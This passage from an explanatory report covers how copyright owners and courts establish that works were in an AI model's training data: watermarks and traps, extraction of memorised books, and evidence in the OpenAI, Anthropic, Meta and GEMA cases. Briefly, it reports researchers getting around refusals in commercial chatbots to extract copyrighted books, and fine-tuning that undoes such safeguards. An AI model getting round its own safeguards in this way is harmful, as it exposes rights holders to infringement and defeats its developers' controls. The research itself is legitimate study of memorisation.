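The second condition is that the choice must not influence other texts. A made-up character name could spread through reviews, just as "Harry Potter" did. Zhang and colleagues suggest a meaningless string hidden in a web page's code, where a crawler would collect it but readers would not see it.

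A successful test shows that the training data contained text carrying the mark, but a mark in one chapter does not show that the developer had the others. Reviewers who quote a sentence would not normally reproduce a hidden string, so the mark helps to rule out quotation. A website that copied the whole page might reproduce it, but that site would also have copied the work. An owner could also give each licensee a different mark, which would help to show whose copy the developer obtained.

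### Copyright traps

Publishers used a similar idea long before language models. Mapmakers added fictitious streets, and dictionary editors invented entries, to catch competitors who copied them. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) adapted this idea to model training in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. A trap is a unique passage that the owner inserts into a document many times.

The researchers worked with the developers of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. Another model wrote the traps, which were sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens. The researchers inserted them into 7,500 public-domain books, one trap per book, repeating each up to 1,000 times. They made the non-member traps the same way but left them out of the training data, so the two groups did not differ in date or style.

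Existing membership tests barely did better than chance on ordinary books in CroissantLLM's training data. With 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose to 0.748. Short and medium-length traps repeated 100 times were not detectable. In the later review, the same researchers tested the traps again by comparing CroissantLLM with LLaMA 2. The AUC was 0.542 for 10 repetitions, 0.617 for 100 and 0.704 for 1,000. Traps made of less predictable text were easier to detect.

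One thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment. No publisher could print a book with that many copies in it, but a website could hide the traps from readers or spread them across many articles. An AUC of 0.748 would be modest evidence for any one book. Zhang and colleagues note that the study did not use the ranking test, which would have given each trap an exact p-value.

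Repetition also makes traps vulnerable to the programs that developers use to remove duplicates. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes "fuzzy" traps, in which the owner inserts slightly different versions of a passage instead of exact copies. Programs that remove only exact duplicates would miss them, though stricter ones might not.

### Data watermarks

A watermark is a randomly chosen change made across many documents. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) studied two kinds in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*. One inserts the same random sequence of characters into each document. The other follows a random pattern to replace ordinary letters with characters that look the same but have different computer codes. Both require the owner to have several documents, and both give a known false-positive rate because the owner can compare the chosen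 watermark with others drawn in the same way.

Wei and colleagues found that a watermark became harder to detect as the training set grew, but remained strong if the model also grew. To check this on a large model, they looked at BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters whose training data already contained hashes (random-looking strings that software calculates from files). They could reliably detect a hash that occurred at least 90 times. A news publisher could reach that number with 90 articles, but most novelists have not written enough books to do so. Cleaning programs might also remove a random string or convert the lookalike letters back to ordinary ones.

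Another kind of watermark changes word choice. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a program rewrites the text with a slight preference for the green ones. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which such a watermark could be detected when 5 per cent of the training text carried it. But 5 per cent of a trillion-token dataset is 50 billion tokens, far more than any publisher owns.

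*STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports better results for small amounts of text. The owner rewrites each item several times with different keys, publishes one version and keeps the others for comparison. The researchers inserted sets of exam-style questions into 6.7 billion tokens of further training data for a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each set appeared only once and made up less than 0.001 per cent of the data (under 67,000 tokens). STAMP detected the questions, whereas ordinary dataset inference detected only two of the sets. STAMP gave no false positives on similar sets left out of the training data.

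This experiment suggests that marks do not always need to be repeated, although a commercial model's training data would dilute them in far more text. The method also requires the owner to publish a machine-written rephrasing. That may be acceptable for exam questions or product descriptions, but few novelists or journalists would allow it.

### The SIGIL simulation

*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes five types of mark, including rare words, invented phrases, unusual word order and identifiers in computer code. The owner would deposit the marks in a sealed record and later compare the model's predictions for them with its predictions for similar control texts. In 36,000 trials, the method had an overall AUC of 0.892. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, it detected 33 to 78 per cent of marked collections, depending on model size and the share of documents marked.

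All the trials were simulations, and Weinberg did not train a language model. For each trial, a program drew 30 random numbers to represent the model's predictions and raised their average if the simulated developer had used the marks. A formula based on earlier research determined the size of the increase. The results therefore show how well the test would work if real models responded to the marks according to the formula. The main uncertainty is whether they do, given how many repetitions CroissantLLM needed.

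The simulated robustness to data cleaning has the same limitation. The AUC fell only from 0.902 to 0.891 when 73 per cent of the marks survived the removal of near-duplicates. It was still 0.864 when the developer paraphrased everything. Weinberg attributes this to marks that associate a subject with a distinctive claim, which can survive rewording. But an invented claim may mislead readers, and if other people repeat it, the model could learn it without the owner's document. The error rate also depends on well-chosen control texts, unless the owner drew the marks and controls at random from the same pool.

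### Limits of random marks

Owners can use random marks to protect only future publications. An owner can add one to a new edition of an old book, but the test would not show whether a developer copied the earlier edition. A negative result is also inconclusive, because the developer may have used the work after removing the mark, or the model may have retained too little of it. More generally, *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that people who can plant text in the training data can push membership scores up or down.

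Most of the works in current lawsuits were published before anyone proposed these methods, so their owners cannot use them. Zhang and colleagues accept one other kind of proof that needs no preparation, which is to make the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word.

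## When a model reproduces the text itself

Extraction means getting a model to output training text word for word, or nearly so. It is the strongest evidence available that a single sequence was in the training data. A model is extremely unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance, and a judge can compare the output with the original instead of relying on a statistical score.

### Why length rules out chance

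Suppose an examiner gives a model a prefix, meaning some text from a book, and asks how likely it is to continue with exactly the next j tokens. The answer is the product of the model's probabilities for those tokens:

P = p(t₁ | prefix) × p(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × p(tⱼ | prefix, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁) = e^(−j × L)

With a loss of 2 per token on the continuation, the model would produce the right ten tokens about once in 500 million attempts, and the right 50 tokens about once in 10⁴³. With a loss of 0.02, it would produce the right 50 tokens 37 per cent of the time. Researchers call a passage memorised when they can recover it by having the model produce it.

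Most training leaves a much weaker trace. In the OLMo 2 experiment, training on a document once made its tokens about 2.2 per cent more probable. Over 50 tokens, that would triple P, but only to three in 10⁴³, which is still effectively zero. Extraction therefore works only for text that the model has learned unusually well.

The argument also holds only if the model had no other access to the text. A chatbot that can search the web may copy an article it has just found, and a user may have pasted the passage into the conversation. An examiner has to rule out both before attributing the output to training.

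### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text from 200 books could be extracted from 14 open-weight models. Half of the books were a random sample from Books3. The researchers chose the other half, which included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

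If a model's weights are public, an examiner can calculate P without generating any text. Cooper and colleagues used prefixes and continuations of 50 tokens, or about 38 words each. They counted a continuation as extracted if P was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through the book. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

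The 0.1 per cent threshold refers to the chance that the model outputs the passage, not the chance of a false accusation. To check for false positives, the researchers tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting the training data. In one, a novel, the only extracted text was the copyright notice. The highest probability for any other passage was about 1 in 10 quadrillion.

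The table shows the coverage of two novels at two stricter thresholds. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, P ≥ 1% | The same, P ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, P ≥ 1% | The same, P ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

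At the standard 0.1 per cent threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was 96.3 per cent for *Harry Potter*, 49.1 per cent for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* and 12.5 per cent for Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Coverage was below 2 per cent for most of the 200 books. An average across the collection would have hidden these differences. About 0.6 per cent of random Books3 passages were extractable from the same model, yet it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

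Coverage does not measure how much of a book a reader could get from the model, because each continuation depends on a prefix from the real book. Someone would need at least half of *The Alchemist* to recover the rest this way. *Harry Potter* was an exception, because Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the whole novel from only the first few words, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

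### Books in commercial chatbots

Commercial services usually withhold token probabilities, and many refuse to recite copyrighted books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial models would still reproduce long passages. In August and September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on 13 books. Eleven were under US copyright, and the other two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, were in the public domain.

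The researchers gave each model only a short passage from the start of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a direct request to continue it, but the team had to get around safeguards in the other two. A program compared the output with the book and counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched almost exactly and appeared in the right order. This is much stricter than the usual standard of about 38 words.

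| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Longest passage from *Harry Potter* (words) | Longest from *The Hobbit* | Longest from *A Game of Thrones* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 8,835 | 1,091 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 205 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 571 | 138 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 1,816 | 836 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94 per cent of each of *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. A small percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4 per cent of *Harry Potter* was about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* was about 3,700.

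Ahmed and colleagues had chosen mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, so the results do not show how often a typical book could be extracted. The results also cannot be used to rank the models, because each had different settings and the researchers mostly reported the best run for each book. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cut-offs, and could not extract it from any of them.

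None of GPT-4.1's output for *A Game of Thrones* counted as extraction, although the model wrote scenes with the novel's characters and plot. It could have learned those from summaries and reviews, so such scenes are much weaker evidence that it was trained on the novel than a matching passage of 1,000 words would be.

Safeguards may also hide text that a model has memorised. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that further training can make commercial models reproduce much more text from copyrighted books, including books by authors whose work was not in the additional training data.

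### From an extracted passage to a document

Ahmed and colleagues claimed that the training data had contained the extracted passages in nearly the same words. They extended this claim to whole books only for the four that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced almost in full.

Short passages that a model reproduces from a book often appear in other sources too. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model reproduced text from four small areas of the book. These passages were widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, so reproducing them is almost no evidence that a developer used Coates's book.

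In other cases, the quoted words do belong to the claimant. The seven largest models in the study, from four different developers, had memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*. Both contain famous lines that appear on many websites, so the developers may have collected them without having a copy of the novel.

An examiner can test this explanation by searching the web for the extracted passages. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues searched two large web collections, totalling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the passages they extracted. About 61 per cent of the passages, and 90 per cent of those longer than 150 words, were in neither collection. But 80 of the 81 books in the study were in Books3 or LibGen. Together, these findings are good circumstantial evidence that the developers had complete copies. However, a search for exact matches misses pages with small differences in wording,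 and no outsider can search everything a developer collected.

It also matters where in the book the passages come from. If 40 passages come from all parts of a novel and nobody appears to have quoted them, the most natural explanation is that the developer had a complete copy. If all 40 come from the opening chapter, the developer may have had only a free sample. Even if the model reproduces the whole book, that does not show which file the developer used, because a popular novel exists in many editions and pirated copies. A misprint or spelling found in only one edition can sometimes narrow the choice if the model reproduces it.

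Books that include previously published work raise a similar difficulty. The main essays in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* first appeared in *The Atlantic*, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of the book. The book was in Books3, but the model may also have learned the essays from the magazine's website or copies of it. Either source would support a claim about the essays, but for a claim about the material Coates added for the book, the examiner would need to show that the model reproduces passages from that material.

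### What a failed extraction shows

A model's failure to reproduce a book does not prove that the developer left the book out of the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on Books3, which contained *Sandman Slim*, yet less than 0.4 per cent of that novel was extractable. An examiner who used extraction as the test for membership would have missed the novel, along with most of the other books in the study.

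The amount recovered also depends on the length of the prefix and on whether the model refuses to continue. Lengthening the prefixes from 50 to 800 tokens raised coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B from 12.5 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. Longer prefixes did not make everything extractable, nor did they produce false positives on the new books. Among the commercial models, GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. Ahmed and colleagues caution that such a refusal does not rule out memorisation of the rest.

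Two experts who test the same model may therefore report very different amounts of reproduced text and both be right. They need to disclose the length of their prefixes, the number of attempts and all the failures, not only the most striking passage. For commercial services, they should also keep the full output, because developers withdraw old models. Anthropic, for example, had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its Claude app by late November 2025.

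Cooper and colleagues argue that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation because the results vary so much from book to book. Each copyright owner would need separate tests, and many would find almost no memorised text. The *Bartz* class avoided this problem because its claims concerned files that Anthropic had downloaded. Lemley, a co-author and Stanford law professor, discloses that he has represented AI companies in copyright cases.

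### Whether memorised text is a copy inside the model

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023) that memorisation is an exception to how models normally use their training data. He says training mostly extracts patterns and associations from many works and does not retain the original expression of any one of them, which supports the view that training is a "nonexpressive" use, like building a search index. But he accepts that this description no longer fits a model that memorises a work and reproduces it. He also identifies conditions that make memorisation more likely, such as many duplicates of the same work in the training data.

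By Sag's reasoning, an extracted passage is important evidence about the work it came from but weak evidence about the rest of the training data. Llama's reproduction of *Harry Potter* would undermine Meta's account of how the model used that novel, but would reveal little about its use of *Sandman Slim*. The measured differences between books fit this part of his argument well. His view that memorisation in language models is an edge case, formed before these studies, fits the evidence less well, since researchers have now extracted whole popular novels from several models.

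A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann took the opposing view in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), arguing that a model contains a copy of any text it has memorised. They reasoned that extracted text must be encoded in the model's parameters because "There is nowhere else it could be." A hard drive holding the weights of Llama 3.1 70B seems to be a copy of *Harry Potter* under the United States statute, because a computer can reproduce the novel from it, even though nobody could find the text by reading the weights.

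Defendants reply that weights are only statistical correlations, but that does not explain why the format of the information should matter if the model can output the whole text. Their argument is stronger when the model produces a passage only once in a thousand attempts, and only when prompted with the preceding paragraph. Courts would have to decide how much text must be recoverable, and how easily, before the model counts as a copy.

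Whether a model is a copy of a work affects people who distribute models as well as those who train them. Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times from one website in May 2025. If the model is a copy of a novel, each download could be an unlicensed distribution. Statutory damages would be limited to one award per work, but Cooper and colleagues point out that a court could order the destruction of infringing copies, which might include the model. Fair use could protect the developer.

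### The Munich and London rulings

The first major European ruling on this question came from the Munich Regional Court on 11 November 2025. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court compared the output with the lyrics and ruled out coincidence because of the lyrics' length and complexity. It held that both the lyrics memorised in the model and those in the output were infringing copies, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the output. Ahmed and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal.

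On 31 July 2026, the same court went further in a case over six compositions brought against Suno, whose AI system generates songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying the works for training in the United States, by memorising them in the model, by offering the model to the public and through its output. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some information but still hold a recognisable copy. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reported that Suno must pay damages.

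The High Court in London reached the opposite result a week before the first Munich ruling. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claims about training and output before the judgment, partly because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country.

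Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an "article" under the relevant provisions (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that an article must itself be a copy to count as an infringing copy. According to Mondaq's summary, the court found that Stable Diffusion did not retain copies of the training images, so the claim failed.

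The two courts disagree less than their results suggest, because the facts before them differed. The Munich judges had evidence that the model produced complete lyrics in response to simple requests. The London judge found that the model in her case did not store the works at all. Even under her interpretation, a British claimant with evidence like that for *Harry Potter* and Llama 3.1 70B could argue that the language model does contain a copy.

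Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. It argued that an article can be an infringing copy without containing a copy, and that it is enough if making the article in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, according to *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* that the judge said the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

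The appeal could change which kind of evidence matters in Britain. If Getty wins, a claimant would mainly have to show that the developer copied the work while making the model, and evidence that the work was in the training data could support that. If Stability wins, the claimant would need evidence that the finished model contains the work, which only something like extraction could provide.

Claims about output can also succeed without any evidence of training. In the *Like Company* case, Advocate General Szpunar advised against answering the training questions but suggested that Google could be liable for infringing responses from Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A reproduced article can therefore infringe even if the chatbot got it from a web search, in which case the output would not be evidence of training.

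### The American cases on output

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by 13 authors, Meta did not deny that it had trained Llama on their books, so extraction mattered to its fair use defence rather than as proof of training. Judge Vince Chhabria found in June 2025 that Llama could not produce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to make it repeat its training data. This helped Meta, because a model that reproduces so little text cannot replace the book.

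Cooper and colleagues, whose initial work came before the ruling, obtained similar results for most of the plaintiffs' books, including Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. But they also found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Coates, another plaintiff. That result is compatible with the 50-word limit if the limit applied to each output separately, because the researchers measured continuations of only about 38 words. A model could reproduce most of a book in thousands of such fragments without any output exceeding 50 words. A court that wants to know whether the model contains the book should therefore ask how much of the book it can reproduce in total, as well as how long the longest passage is.

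*Concord v. Anthropic* is a more direct test, because song lyrics are short enough for a chatbot to reproduce in full in one answer. Music publishers have asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the copyrights in the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's output (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic says it trained Claude on the lyrics, so the publishers do not need a membership test to show this.

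Anthropic argues that training is fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear in the output (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). The publishers answer that the output shows why Anthropic copied the lyrics (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). Cooper and colleagues suggest that the case against a developer is stronger when simple requests produce the text than when it takes hundreds of attempts.

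At a hearing in October 2026, Lee appeared open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use. She also said that "mash-up" lyrics, which combine material from different songs, might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that at a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute. A judge dismissed publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

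Lee's question about categories matters for the evidence as well as for fair use. A publisher can compare a complete lyric in Claude's output with one registered song, line by line. A mash-up may contain a few words from each of several songs, too few to rule out chance or quotation for any of them, and the publisher would have to show which words came from which song.

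## How the use of works has been proved in lawsuits

In the main American lawsuits, claimants have relied mostly on the developer's own files, messages and admissions to show which works it used. How much evidence they need depends on the stage of the case. The complaint only has to make the claim plausible. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, if no important fact is in genuine dispute.

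### Pleading a claim

A complaint must state facts from which a court could reasonably infer that the defendant is liable. Three rulings from the federal court for the Northern District of California show how closely those facts have to connect a work to a model.

In September 2025, Judge Eumi Lee let writers and visual artists continue with claims over six Google products, including Gemini and the image generator Imagen, but rejected their claims over ten others. The complaint mentioned those ten only once, in what Lee took to be a list of every generative model Google had developed, according to Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit* (2025). The plaintiffs had not alleged that any of their works were in the training data for those ten.

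In a lawsuit by authors against the AI companies Databricks and MosaicML, the court first dismissed the claim over DBRX, a series of Databricks models, but said the authors could try again if discovery produced supporting facts. Judge Charles Breyer allowed the revised claim in April 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2026). The authors alleged that Databricks had copied their books during DBRX's early development, but not that the final training data contained them. Breyer found this sufficient at this stage and said statements by Databricks employees supported the inference. He postponed the question of whether the copying was too remote from the finished model until the court had evidence.

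The copying alleged in the case could have happened without leaving any trace in DBRX. If Databricks left the books out of the final training data, even a perfect membership test would give a negative result, but the company might still be liable for the earlier copies.

In May 2026, Judge Jon Tigar ruled that three authors had plausibly alleged that Nvidia trained a model called Megatron 345M on a dataset that included their books. He also refused to dismiss claims about "unidentified models", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026). A claim can therefore sometimes proceed without naming a model. Naming one is not enough, however, since Lee had rejected claims over ten models that the plaintiffs named.

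### File names, catalogues and hashes

Anthropic's download of Books3 shows how a developer's files can identify works. In early 2021, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded 196,640 records, each of which paired the text of a book with a file name, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. One record had the file name "Lindbergh – A. Scott.Berg.epub.txt". Anthropic's expert compared the record's opening paragraphs with the Google Books preview of A. Scott Berg's *Lindbergh* and concluded that both texts appeared to come from the same book.

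Books3 included books by all three authors who brought the *Bartz* case. Poor labelling kept the collection out of the class action, but it is a smaller obstacle for a single author, who can search for her own title or for sentences from her book.

MosaicML has also admitted downloading Books3. After such an admission, a claimant still has to show that her book was in the developer's copy, which a search of the files can establish. If she claims that the developer trained on her book, she also needs records of how it built its training data.

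LibGen's catalogue made identification easier. Each row listed a book's title, author, edition, publisher and ISBN, and a hash calculated from the file's contents. The same file always produces the same hash, so an examiner can calculate the hash of a file on Anthropic's systems and find the matching row. An Anthropic employee swore that the company had never relied on the catalogue to identify specific books. But the co-founder had downloaded it and explained its columns to colleagues, and Judge Alsup thought a jury could treat it as Anthropic's own list of what it had copied.

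A file's hash changes if anyone alters a single character, so it cannot match two versions of a book. The plaintiffs' expert, Ben Zhao, therefore proposed comparing sentences:

1. A program splits the known book into sentences and discards any with fewer than ten words, to avoid matches on common phrases.
2. It calculates a hash for each remaining sentence, then does the same for the unknown file.
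3. It compares the two sets of hashes. If the match is imperfect, it checks whether the shared sentences are bunched together or spread through the file, which helps to distinguish a copy of the book from another book that quotes it.
4. A person reviews any doubtful case.

Zhao used this method to find the named plaintiffs' books among Anthropic's LibGen files. Anthropic's expert found no instance of the method identifying a book that Anthropic did not have, but he questioned how similar two texts should be to count as a match.

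Records like these are document-level evidence. A file name or catalogue entry applies to the whole file and usually leads to a title, so nobody has to score passages and combine the results. The evidence is as good for an obscure novel as for *Harry Potter*, because it does not depend on what the model retained. If a near-duplicate causes confusion, the examiner can open the file and read it.

Catalogues contain mistakes. Anthropic's expert cited a list of errors in LibGen that had about one entry for every 400 books, though users had probably not reported every error.

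More importantly, a download record does not show that the developer trained on the file. This did not matter to the *Bartz* class, whose claims concerned the downloads. An owner who sues over training must also show which files went into a dataset and which models the developer trained on it. General statements are less useful for this. For example, Anthropic's models had a "performance hit" after the company stopped training on pirated books, which is evidence that it had trained on such books but not that it had used any particular one.

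### Inspecting the training data

Claimants can ask to search the training data itself. OpenAI provided computers for the New York Times to do this, and in 2024 the two sides argued over search results that had disappeared from one of them. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI says that a settings change the newspaper had requested erased the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the newspaper only had to run its searches again.

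In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training datasets. Their lawyers say that an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier statements, according to the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. If they are right, evidence for some articles may be missing partly because OpenAI did not run searches when it could have.

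Plaintiffs also cannot inspect datasets they don't know about. In the Google case, the writers and artists learned of several more web-crawled datasets from a witness's testimony in September 2025. They asked to inspect these datasets, arguing that Google had used them somewhere in its training process, which in their view included later training stages and experiments on the effect of different data. Google replied that the case concerned only the first stage, pretraining, and that all but one of the datasets had never been used to train the models at issue. It also said that finding datasets and converting them into a reviewable form had already taken "many hundreds of engineering hours".

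### Books in the OpenAI litigation

The cases that authors and news publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft are before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. All sides asked for summary judgment in September 2026, and their filings show what each considers its best evidence after years of discovery.

The Class Plaintiffs (2026) rely mainly on downloads from LibGen. They say in their brief that an OpenAI employee downloaded books from the site in October and November 2018, and that two others later downloaded more. OpenAI called the resulting datasets "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" internally, but changed the names to "Books1" and "Books2" in its published paper on GPT-3. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI used versions of these datasets to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

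OpenAI (2026) agrees that it trained those two models on books from LibGen, but says it did not use LibGen downloads for the other five models in the case. It trained the later models on Common Crawl and material from other public websites. It accepts that "some, if not all" of the authors' books, or portions of them, are on those websites.

The plaintiffs say that the defendants "do not dispute that they copied Plaintiffs' works", but OpenAI's own wording is narrower. For this motion only, OpenAI does not dispute that it used "one or more" of 212 books to train some of its models. Stein can decide the fair use question on that basis, but OpenAI has not specified which books it used or which models it trained on them. It could still contest individual titles at a trial. The plaintiffs want judgment on 194 works, so they need evidence for each one.

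Microsoft's role is harder to establish from the records. It gave OpenAI parts of its Bing search index. The authors' expert, Shawn Shan, identified 8 of the books in an earlier transfer and 24 in a later one. Microsoft (2026) calls the evidence "inconclusive" and says it had no part in the LibGen downloads.

In their public briefs, neither the authors nor the defendants rely on a statistical membership test to show which books OpenAI used, although the authors' brief is heavily redacted. The experts searched real chatbot conversations for text from the books, mainly because the amount of text that users receive bears on fair use. The table includes a similar search from the news cases.

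| Works | Search by | Conversations searched | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | OpenAI's expert | 20 million (ChatGPT) | 14 |
| Books | The authors' side | 108 million (ChatGPT) | 31 |
| Books | The authors' expert | 8.2 million (Microsoft's Copilot) | 24 |
| News articles | OpenAI's expert | 20 million (ChatGPT) | 24 |

These searches would be a poor way to find out which books OpenAI used. Even if every match in the first row came from a different book, the search would identify only 14 of the 212. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and uses a filter to block some of it. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

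Shan also tried to extract text from the models directly. He used about 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which supplied a passage from a book and asked the model to continue it. Fewer than 1 per cent produced a match of 30 words. The longest match was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, which OpenAI points out is only 0.62 per cent of the novel. That percentage is relevant to whether ChatGPT replaces the book. But 1,899 consecutive matching words are far more than is needed to rule out chance, so they are evidence that the training data contained the passage.

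### News articles in the OpenAI litigation

The news publishers have many more works, and most of the articles reached OpenAI in large web collections. Their claims cover more than 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts believe it trained on only 6.3 million of them, and that there is no evidence of copying for the other 4.5 million.

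OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) refers to the company's "alleged use" of the articles, but acknowledges that both OpenAI's filtered version of Common Crawl and the web datasets OpenAI built itself included some news articles. The acknowledgment does not identify any specific article.

One of OpenAI's sources, the New York Times Annotated Corpus, is much easier to match to works. It is a research dataset of more than 1.8 million articles, nearly everything the newspaper published between January 1987 and June 2007. OpenAI obtained it from the Linguistic Data Consortium under a licence for non-commercial language research, education and technology development. Because its contents are known, evidence that OpenAI acquired the dataset is also evidence that it acquired each article in it.

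For web collections, the publishers compare their articles with the text in the defendants' copies. The Times and the Daily News group first remove quotations and all characters other than letters, then apply two tests. At least 80 per cent of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts must share 16 consecutive words. The publishers ask for summary judgment only on articles that pass both tests. An article of 500 words has 498 three-word sequences, so at least 399 must match.

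Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and PCMag, uses a different method. It counts a text as an exact match if "containment" is at least 95 per cent, which presumably means that the copy includes 95 per cent of the article's words. For a revised version, containment must be at least 80 per cent and the Jaccard similarity must exceed 50 per cent:

Jaccard similarity = (distinct words in both texts) / (distinct words in either text)

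Suppose an article has 200 distinct words, and 170 of them also appear on a web page with 250 distinct words. Containment is 170/200, or 85 per cent, and the Jaccard similarity is 170/280, or 61 per cent, so the article passes. If the page had 1,000 distinct words, the Jaccard similarity would be only 170/1,030, or 17 per cent. The Jaccard requirement helps exclude long pages that happen to contain most of an article's vocabulary.

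The publishers want a jury to decide on articles that fall below these thresholds. They also want the court to award statutory damages per article rather than per newspaper issue, which makes matching each article separately more important. Like Zhao's comparison of sentences, this method measures the similarity of two texts that a person can read. An opposing expert can dispute the thresholds but can also check any match by eye.

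By OpenAI's account of the expert evidence, the publishers claim that the company trained on 58 per cent of all the articles in the case. Extraction identified far fewer. The experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts and had access to non-public GPT models. According to OpenAI, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of those publishers' articles, and on average less than 4.4 per cent of the text of each.

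### Where the records run out

Developers sometimes delete datasets. The Class Plaintiffs say OpenAI deleted its LibGen files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns, and they rely partly on records the company made during the deletion. Law360 reported that in November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to hand over their internal communications about the deleted datasets. If a developer had kept no lists or messages about a deleted dataset, the models trained on it might be the best evidence left. The news publishers' access to non-public GPT models suggests that a court could let an expert test a model the developer no longer offers to customers.

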